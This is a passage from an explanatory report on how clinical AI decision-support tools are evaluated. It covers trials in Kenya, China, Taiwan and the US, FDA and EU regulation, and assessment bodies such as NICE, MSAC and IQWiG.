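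Some studies have instead compared patient outcomes between periods or hospitals with and without an alert, whether or not staff answered it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two. When 19 US hospitals introduced a general deterioration alert at different times, patients who crossed the alert threshold had a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days at hospitals already using it. Specially trained nurses reviewed those alerts remotely and called the hospital's rapid-response team, so the result includes their effect. In two emergency departments that introduced a sepsis alert called COMPOSER, the death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from earlier trends. Other improvements in care could have contributed to both results.

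The same review found two randomised trials of AI sepsis alerts, neither of which had mortality as its primary outcome. In a US emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with an alert and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for standard care. This is encouraging evidence on an outcome that matters to patients, but it comes from one hospital, and the pharmacist's involvement may have mattered more than the prediction.

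In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, the AI alert had an AUC of 0.93, well above those of conventional sepsis scores. Investigators compared it with a rule-based alert in 574 patients. The AI alert shortened the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46, but the trial was far too small to show whether this difference affected survival.

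## Do better clinical decisions lead to better health?

Time to antibiotics, the number of diagnostic errors and the quality of a treatment plan are all process measures. Improving them helps patients only if worse decisions would have caused some harm. Researchers in Kenya have tested this link unusually directly by measuring clinicians' errors in one study of an AI tool and patients' outcomes in the next study, which used nearly the same tool.

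Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the AI Consult tool into its electronic records. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to ask. Whenever an officer finishes part of a record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still decides what to do.

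### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which visits had involved the tool. They rated each part from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically important error.

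| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The error rates are approximate, calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits per error avoided (about 14 for treatment errors).

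The table covers the last seven weeks of the study, after Penda had begun pressing clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, whose alerts the software hid. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group.

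Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered. Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Even if those errors caused every case in which a patient in that group felt no better, more than nine in ten patients whose treatment was wrong would still have felt better within about a week.

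### A trial that counted treatment failures

Four days after that study ended, Penda's clinics began a trial to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Research assistants who did not know whether a patient's clinician had AI Consult phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which of the reported events were treatment failures.

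A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, or a safety event such as death, a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions are process measures, so the primary outcome combined process and health measures, though it was much closer to patients' health than a rating of notes. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

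| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis, rated from notes | Five-point scale | Five-point scale | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan, rated from notes | Five-point scale | Five-point scale | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
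| Started treatment for newly diagnosed hypertension | 17% | 24% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the tool in the first four rows, and a ratio below 1 favours it in the last two. The tool clearly improved the rated notes, but the trial did not show that it reduced treatment failures.

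### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 among 4,654 without it, so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The most likely reason for the difference is that the investigators randomised officers, who saw very different numbers of patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

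In an invented example, a tool reduces failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most of the patients seen with it are at the clinic where failures are common. Because of this imbalance, the tool can appear to increase failures when the clinics' results are combined.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
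| Both clinics | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. The tool had the better result at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the model pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent. With only 196 failures in the trial, the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

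The confidence interval corresponds to about 11 to 22 failures per 1,000 patients in the intervention group, compared with 20 per 1,000 in the control group. The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and the interval rules out an effect that large. It also rules out an increase of more than about 8% in the odds of failure. The result is still compatible with a reduction of a quarter or with no effect.

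If errors caused every treatment failure, and the tool prevented 13% of errors, as in the 2025 study, failures would fall by about 13%, to between 17 and 18 per 1,000. That is well inside the interval, so the trial doesn't contradict the earlier study, but it had little chance of confirming it. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

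### Explanations for the missing benefit

The trial's data support the explanation that there were too few failures to detect a modest effect. Failures may have been rare because about 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection and only 1.5% were over 55. In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, another investigator, points out that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning would then change few outcomes.

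There is also good evidence that officers left useful advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28%. The investigators added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the larger gains in the 2025 study came after coaching by Penda. But following more of the advice would have prevented failures only among the few patients who would not otherwise have recovered.

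The higher ratings may reflect better notes more than better care. In both studies, the physicians judged quality from the written record, and AI Consult points out what is missing from that record. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. In the trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. Blinding the raters would not remove this problem, because they could still rate a fuller note higher even when the patient received the same drugs.

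When Korom and colleagues had language models repeat the ratings, GPT-4.1 put the reduction in treatment errors at 22%, compared with the physicians' 13%. They suggest that the gap may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had been revising their notes until one language model flagged no more problems, so another model from the same company might well rate the notes favorably. The physicians' ratings had a different weakness, since two physicians reading the same notes agreed only modestly about whether there was an error. But random disagreement of that kind would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

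Prescriptions and referrals are a partial check on whether care improved, because they record what clinicians did. None of the trial's measures of prescribing, hypertension care or malnutrition care improved significantly. The confidence intervals for correct antibiotic use and for starting hypertension treatment both exclude an improvement as large as the one in rated treatment plans. This supports the idea that notes improved more than care did, although these measures cover only some patients.

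Care changed as well as the notes. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, more than the $0.04 the language model cost, though the investigators had not planned this analysis in advance. NPR also describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinical officer listened to his heart only because a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often this happens, but better notes alone would not have helped that child.

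Penda had plenty of room to improve clinical decisions, though its rate of bad outcomes was already low. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's existing standards left little room for improvement, and an earlier, rule-based system had raised adherence to clinical guidelines from about 40% to over 90%. But fewer than half of the control group's patients with fever received correct antibiotic treatment, and the 2025 raters found treatment errors in most visits.

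If the tool improved the treatment of long-term illness, a short follow-up could miss the benefit. But there was no sign of such improvement for the conditions the trial tracked. Officers with the tool diagnosed new hypertension in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, and they identified fewer people as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). The investigators think the tool may have moved some at-risk people into the group already known to have diabetes. A benefit to someone like the boy with the heart defect could still take years to appear.

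The 2025 study also ended so soon before the trial that it could have affected the trial's results. During that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, so they seem to have learnt to avoid common mistakes. If the trial assigned clinicians without regard to their earlier groups, perhaps half of its control group had just spent up to eleven weeks using the tool. Any skill they kept would have narrowed the difference between the trial's groups, but can't have eliminated it, because the ratings of notes still differed.

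Even the outcome measure could make good care look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were more likely to go elsewhere when they didn't get the medicines they felt they needed. A tool that stopped unnecessary antibiotics might therefore lead to more return visits, which could count as treatment failures. This probably had little effect in the trial, because officers prescribed antibiotics to about three-quarters of patients with fever in both groups.

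### Stroke care in China

Decision support is more likely to produce a measurable benefit when bad outcomes are common and proven treatments exist. Patients who have just had an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain, are at high risk of another, and several drugs lower that risk. In the GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial, hospitals in China used software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments from guidelines.

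*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reported results for 21,603 patients at 77 hospitals, 38 of which had the software. Within three months, 2.9% of patients at the hospitals with the software had a new stroke, a heart attack or a fatal vascular event, compared with 3.9% at the others (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The reduction lasted for a year.

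The Chinese trial found a 26% lower rate of bad outcomes, and the Kenyan trial found 23% lower odds. These estimates are almost the same, but the Chinese trial recorded 736 events and the Kenyan trial 196. The significance tests alone are therefore not enough to conclude that decision support works for stroke but fails in primary care.

The headline figure from the Chinese trial also has caveats. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes an open-label trial, so doctors knew whether their hospital had the software. It also reports that the investigators randomised 80 hospitals, three more than appear in the results. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* notes that physicians in the intervention group also received training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between hospitals in usual care and later outpatient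 care may have affected the findings.

Two other clinical outcomes, disability and death, did not clearly improve. In preliminary results reported by NeurologyLive (2024), disability at three months was more common with the software (11.8%) than without it (9.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported that fewer patients died within a year with the software (3.0%) than without it (3.5%). The final paper found no significant difference in either outcome. The earlier analysis may not have fully accounted for similarities among patients treated at the same hospital.

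GOLDEN BRIDGE II also measured the quality of care, using a score based on 13 recommended steps. Patients at hospitals with the software received 91.4% of the steps they were eligible for, compared with 89.8% at the other hospitals. With seven or eight eligible steps per patient, that is about one extra step for every eight patients. Yet the hospitals with the software had one fewer vascular event for every 95 patients. If the extra steps explained the whole benefit, every 12 of them would have prevented one event within three months, a much larger effect than preventive stroke drugs usually have. The software may have helped in ways the score doesn't measure, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke, or other differences between the hospitals may have contributed. An evaluator who saw only the 1.6-point difference in the quality score would have predicted a far smaller benefit.

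### Process measures as surrogates

A process measure is easiest to trust when it records a specific action that treatment trials have shown to help similar patients, such as giving a clot-preventing drug after an ischaemic stroke. An overall rating of a treatment plan is harder to interpret because it combines such actions with fuller notes and with choices that make no difference to the patient. The Kenyan and Chinese trials measured both processes and clinical outcomes, but two trials with different process measures and patients can't establish a trial-level association between process and outcome.

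Most AI trials have measured outcomes even further from patients' health. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published up to November 2023.

| Type of primary outcome | Trials | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or diagnostic performance | 46 | 35 |
| Management of care | 18 | 17 |
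| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 |
| Clinical decisions | 7 | 6 |

Favourable results were reported in 81% of the trials, but that figure is weak evidence that patients' health improved. The management category includes time spent within a target range for blood pressure, and later trials improved this measure without reducing complications. The behaviour category includes whether patients attended a referral. In one trial of clinical decisions, predictions of death led oncologists to have more conversations with patients about serious illness. In another, software that identified patients at high risk of stroke did not lead doctors to prescribe more drugs to prevent clots. Half the trials had 359 patients or fewer, and Han and colleagues warn that investigators may be less likely to publish unfavourable results.

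More recent evidence from hospitals and clinics is still stronger for processes than for outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* covers nine studies published between 2020 and 2025, six of them randomised. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for improvements in care processes and low for outcomes that matter to patients. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of these, the Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts, was randomised. None of the nine studies covered the long-term management of conditions such as diabetes or heart failure.

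The review's search ended in May 2026, just before the AI Consult trial appeared, and its nine studies do not include GOLDEN BRIDGE II. The AI Consult trial would add another case in which decisions were rated better but the effect on patients was uncertain. GOLDEN BRIDGE II would add a second randomised trial in which a primary outcome that matters to patients clearly improved, though neither deaths nor disability clearly fell.

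## What regulators and assessment bodies accept as evidence

A developer can sell a health AI tool in the United States or Europe without running a trial like GOLDEN BRIDGE II. Three decisions then determine whether the tool reaches patients, and evidence that is enough for one may be far too little for the next.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
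| Permission to sell | The FDA in the US, certifying organisations in the EU | Whether the tool is safe and does what its developer claims | Accuracy on stored cases, sometimes a reader study |
| Payment or recommendation | Bodies such as MSAC, NICE and IQWiG, or insurers | Whether patients gain enough compared with current care | Linked evidence, or trials where they exist |
| Adoption | A hospital or clinic | Whether the tool will help its own patients and staff | Published studies plus local testing |

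### Clearance by comparison in the United States

About 98% of devices that need FDA review before sale go through a process called 510(k). The developer picks a predicate, an older device with the same intended use, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. As Shapiro explains in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, the FDA asks whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate despite any technical differences, and whether it raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. Novel devices without a predicate can use the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

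This comparison is why accuracy is usually enough. If the predicate flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the developer of a new tool has to show that it flags them about as well. The developer does not have to show that the new tool saves lives if this was not required for the predicate.

*From X-Rays to AI*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, reports test results for one such tool, BriefCase, which alerts staff to a possible pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). The test used 619 X-rays, 139 of them positive. Sensitivity was 94.2%, specificity was 90.8%, and a notification took 13.1 seconds. These figures correspond to 131 correct flags and 44 false ones, so three in four flags were correct. In a hospital where 1% of chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about one flag in eleven correct. The notification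 time measures the software's speed, not how much sooner a doctor treats the patient.

The FDA expects more evidence when software influences a diagnosis. Federal rules put software that characterises lesions suspected of being cancer in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and leave decisions about diagnosis and care to the clinician. According to the *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* from Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, developers have to test such software on its own and run a reader study to show that it helps clinicians. That evidence reaches the third of Fryback and Thornbury's six levels, two levels below patient outcomes.

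Other devices have had less testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of applications reported a formal clinical trial and 68.6% a retrospective analysis. The remaining 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate device.

Developers also have little reason to claim that their tools improve clinical outcomes. The FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* guidance lists an effect on clinical outcome as a separate level of claim, and gives a higher rate of lasting cancer remission as an example. A developer who claims only that the software marks suspicious lesions does not have to prove such an effect, and the product may sell just as well.

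### Counting the devices with outcome evidence

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
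| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as the primary endpoint, and 3 used a process measure. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only 3 trials, while cardiology had 126 devices and 12 trials.

The count depends heavily on how the researchers searched. They used a program to collect trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then looked for publications linked to those numbers. They also ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality". But they included a trial only if it was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and they could link it to a device.

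The FDA publishes these summaries when it clears a device, so they usually omit trials that begin later. The search could easily miss studies such as the 917-patient trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index, as well as trials by independent academics, whom a developer has no reason to mention in an application. This may partly explain why industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. The researchers also classified trials by primary endpoint, so one that measured survival as a secondary outcome would not have counted. They acknowledge that they could not open every summary and may have missed unregistered studies. Their figure of three is therefore closer to a count of outcome trials traceable from FDA documents than to a count of all outcome trials.

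Other counts are similar. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Six reported data from randomised trials, and three reported patient outcomes. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. These counts show that developers seldom have outcome evidence when they start selling. Later trials may be more common than the counts suggest, because counts based on clearance documents tend to miss them.

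A common reply is that many of these devices don't need an outcome trial. Image-processing software, which the FDA classifies separately from diagnostic software, may only sharpen a scan or outline an organ. A hospital that buys it to save time needs to know that the outlines are accurate and that staff finish sooner, and a trial of mortality would waste money. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically sort the devices by how much they do without a doctor, so we can't tell from their data how many devices fit this description.

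A rough calculation suggests that, even allowing for the reply, most of the devices that could affect patients' health would lack an outcome trial. If four in five of the devices needed no such trial, 3 of the remaining 271 would have had one, or about 1%. If the search had also missed nine in ten outcome trials, the true number would be 30, or 11%. The reply is also weak for a tool like BriefCase. Its developer need only claim that it flags X-rays, but a hospital buys it hoping to treat patients sooner.

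Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers test software on diverse stored data before clearance, run prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then run outcome trials of at least 2,000. Researchers disagree about whether to require trials by default, and a trial of 2,000 patients would often be too small. If 4% of patients in the comparison group died, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the tool roughly halved deaths. The Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts found a smaller effect with almost 16,000 patients, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

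### US policy changes in 2025 and 2026

A 2016 law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so that software needs no FDA clearance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes two of the four conditions software must meet to qualify: it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must give clinicians recommendations rather than directives. Software that reads mammograms or issues alerts from electrocardiograms therefore remains a device. A chatbot that reads a doctor's notes and suggests possible treatments may be excluded, in which case the FDA doesn't review even its accuracy.

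The January 2026 version of this guidance loosened the second of these conditions. Software that gives a single recommendation would normally fail it, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same approach, and notes that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) discusses an example of the remaining limits, in which a long-term cardiovascular risk score can avoid device rules but software that predicts an imminent event cannot.

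The FDA also removed a passage that had made automation bias and time pressure relevant to whether software counts as supporting a clinician. Experiments in which readers accepted wrong AI suggestions are a reason to keep considering automation bias, regardless of the legal definition. The day after removing the passage, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. In it, the FDA had asked developers to show that the software's output is associated with the condition, that the software processes data correctly, and that the output is accurate in the intended patients.

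These changes mostly affect which products the FDA regulates. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says the FDA's treatment of software that counts as a device has not changed. However, the agency is considering a different approach to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, none of which used generative AI.

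In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency says is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that developers would first test a product on standard benchmarks, then seek "clinical confirmation", which could involve stored patient data, silent running, actors playing patients, clinician review or a prospective study. Of these, only a prospective study could measure what happens to patients after clinicians act on the output.

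Medical Device Network (2025) reports that the FDA considers retrospective tests and static benchmarks not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world conditions. The experiment in which chatbots did well on their own but badly with members of the public supports that view.

One idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed this for some devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to do it. The TEMPO pilot goes further by exempting some companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. The value of such data will depend on the comparison group. Many people with depression or anxiety improve without treatment, so improvement among users would not show that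 the product helped them.

### Clinical evidence in the European Union

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires developers of medical software to provide clinical evidence and to justify how much is enough for the product's purpose. For most diagnostic software, an independent certifying organisation then reviews the evidence. The evidence must support the product's intended clinical benefit, which the regulation defines to include outcomes "related to diagnosis" and positive effects on how doctors manage patients. A developer can therefore meet the requirement with a measure of accuracy or a process measure.

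European guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for software into the same three parts as the American guidance that the FDA has withdrawn. For a diagnostic tool, the third part is often sensitivity and specificity in the intended patients. An outcome trial would also satisfy it, but developers rarely need one. Consistent with this, Antonissen and colleagues found that a third of European-certified radiology products had no peer-reviewed evidence. The developers of those products may have given certifiers unpublished studies, which hospitals can't read.

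The EU's AI Act adds another set of rules. Van Kessel, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities*, expect many health applications to fall into its high-risk category because of how the Act interacts with the device regulation. They also say that researchers have yet to agree on suitable endpoints for AI, which weakens both approval and later assessment. Even so, in 2025 Prof. Valmed, a tool that uses a language model to search guidelines and published research, became the first such product to receive European certification as a moderate-risk device.

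### MSAC, NICE and IQWiG

Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues compared the guides of seven assessment bodies, all of which apply a stricter principle that a test's accuracy is not enough evidence on its own. The bodies differ mainly in what they do when no trial has followed patients from test to outcome.

| | MSAC (Australia) | NICE (England) | IQWiG (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a suitable trial | Written chain of argument | Formal model | Commission new research |
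| Use of accuracy studies | First link in the chain | Input to the model | Possible, but no explicit method |
| Cost-effectiveness | One consideration among several | Central | Not always necessary |

The guides in that comparison date from 2011 to 2021. Under MSAC's 2024 guidelines, assessors still trace the effects of a test through changed decisions to patients' health. They start from a claim that patients will do better with the new test, or at least no worse. If the claim is "no worse", they can sometimes leave out the later steps, so a developer who offers software as a cheaper equivalent has less to prove than one who promises better health. MSAC also recognises a "value of knowing", such as reassurance, but only alongside a claim about health.

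NICE's assessors look first for studies that follow patients from test to outcome, and then for evidence they can link in a model. The model usually estimates the cost per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. In 2022 NICE replaced its separate diagnostics manual with a general one that still permits linked evidence. Sometimes there is no evidence even for the first link. In 2023 NICE assessed software for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays ordered by general practitioners. Its reviewers found no eligible study comparing clinicians' readings with and without the software in those patients, and NICE called for more research before the NHS used it.

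The invented screening tool from the linked-evidence calculation shows how much the choice of method can matter. It averted about 0.6 bad outcomes per 10,000 people if the extra cases benefited from treatment as much as existing cases. If the tool costs £5 per person and each bad outcome averted gives someone ten more years of healthy life, that full benefit costs about £8,200 per healthy year, which NICE would normally consider good value. If the extra cases benefit half as much, the cost rises to more than £400,000 per healthy year. The accuracy data can't show which estimate is right, but the model shows how much the cost per healthy year depends on the assumed treatment benefit.

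An assessor following MSAC's approach would describe the same gap in words, stating that nobody had tested the treatment in such mild cases. The committee would then have to judge how much that matters. A written argument is easier to follow than a model, but readers can miss how small a change in one assumption would reverse the conclusion. IQWiG would probably regard the benefit as unproven until someone ran a trial. That protects patients from an optimistic guess about treatment, but a trial able to detect 0.6 fewer bad outcomes per 10,000 people would need tens of millions of participants, so direct evidence may never exist for a tool with such a small effect.

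Software also changes while assessors are studying it. *Health technology assessment of medical devices* (Ming, He and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual life of a device at one to three years, so a trial may end after hospitals have moved to a newer version. The paper describes an approach from European guidance that uses results for the old version as a starting estimate and updates it with data on the new one. This works best when the new version's effect on patients is largely the same, which an assessor can't assume.

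The same guidance recommends a settling-in period before formal evaluation, because people get better at using a device with practice. An assessment of MASAI based only on its first 80,000 women, for example, would have underestimated the eventual increase in detection.

### A hospital's choice

A hospital can learn little from FDA clearance about whether to buy a device. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers behind the count of 1,357 devices, calls clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end" in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. He suggests asking the vendor for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint, whether the patients in the validation study resemble the hospital's own, and who was excluded. He points out that a third of radiology trials (one of three) and 42% of cardiovascular trials (five of twelve)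 excluded pregnant women. These numbers are small, but the exclusions would still matter to a maternity hospital.

For most products, the vendor may have no registration number to give, and the hospital will need to do some testing itself. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. More than half of US hospitals had deployed the model, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital can estimate both figures in a silent trial.

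Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University quoted by MedTech Dive, says academic medical centres already examine AI tools closely, but that it is unclear who should make sure the tools' performance doesn't decline after purchase. Smaller hospitals may not have the staff to do either.

Local testing can show how accurate a tool is, how often it interrupts staff and how often they follow its advice, but it can rarely show whether patients live longer. A hospital that treats 300 patients with sepsis a year, 15% of whom die, would expect 45 deaths. An alert that prevented a tenth of those deaths would reduce the total to about 40, but the total could easily change that much by chance from one year to the next.

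## When a new randomised trial is needed

A trial that measures patients' health can take years and may need more patients than any one hospital treats, so evaluators must decide which tools should have one. Lord, Irwig and Simes proposed a rule for diagnostic tests in *When is measuring sensitivity and specificity sufficient to evaluate a diagnostic test?* (2006).

Under Lord, Irwig and Simes's rule, accuracy studies are enough if the new test is about as sensitive as the old one and is either safer or more specific. Patients with the disease then get the same diagnosis and treatment as before, and the benefit comes from fewer complications of testing or fewer false alarms. If the new test is more sensitive, they say doctors should wait for randomised trials of treatment in the extra cases it finds, unless those cases have the same range and type of disease as the ones the old test finds,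 or treatment works similarly across the whole disease spectrum.

*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) describes a case where extra detection apparently didn't help patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. One group had a series of ultrasound scans. The other had an ultrasound and a blood test, followed by an X-ray of the veins if the blood test was positive but the scan was negative. Doctors found 4% more clots in the second group, but follow-up showed no difference in important clinical outcomes. Rodger and colleagues think the extra clots were probably small ones in the calf that did not matter. A benefit to so few patients would be hard to detect in any trial, but an evaluator who assumed that every extra clot needed treatment would have expected better outcomes.

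In 2012 Lord, Irwig and Simes, with Staub and colleagues, applied similar reasoning to tests that spare patients treatment. Such a test also needs a trial, unless other evidence shows that the benefit to patients correctly spared treatment outweighs the harm to those wrongly spared it.

### Five conditions that call for a trial

The 2006 rule works best for a test whose results doctors already know how to use. If a new scan finds the usual kind of clot, the doctor prescribes the usual drug. With many AI tools, nobody knows how staff will respond or whether their response will help, so the table adds four conditions to the one about extra cases.

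| | A trial is needed if | No trial is needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases | The tool finds cases unlike those in treatment trials | It finds the same kind of cases, or treatment works equally well in the new ones |
| Human response | Nobody knows whether staff will follow, ignore or over-trust the output | The output leads to the same fixed step as before, or a study has measured the response of similar staff |
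| Triggered action | The output prompts an action of unknown benefit | It prompts a treatment that trials have shown to help such patients |
| Hidden harms | The tool could plausibly do harm that the proxy can't register | Evaluators have measured those harms, or can rule them out |
| Net benefit | Plausible estimates include both benefit and harm | Even pessimistic estimates favour using the tool |

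An evaluator needs a new trial unless every condition in the right-hand column is known to hold, but the trial may not have to measure survival. If the only doubt is whether staff will act on an alert, investigators can randomise wards and record what staff do. If the doubt is about extra cases, Staub and colleagues recommend randomised trials of treatment in that subgroup.

The Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert is a clear example of a tool that triggers an action whose effect is unknown. It prompted physicians to attend closely to patients at high risk of death, and no earlier trial could have shown what such a general prompt would achieve. Blood pressure software had a more specific aim, but most trials of higher pressure targets did not show that meeting those targets helped patients.

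### Retinopathy and mammography readers

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes, and trained graders decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Suppose a programme wants to replace the graders with software.

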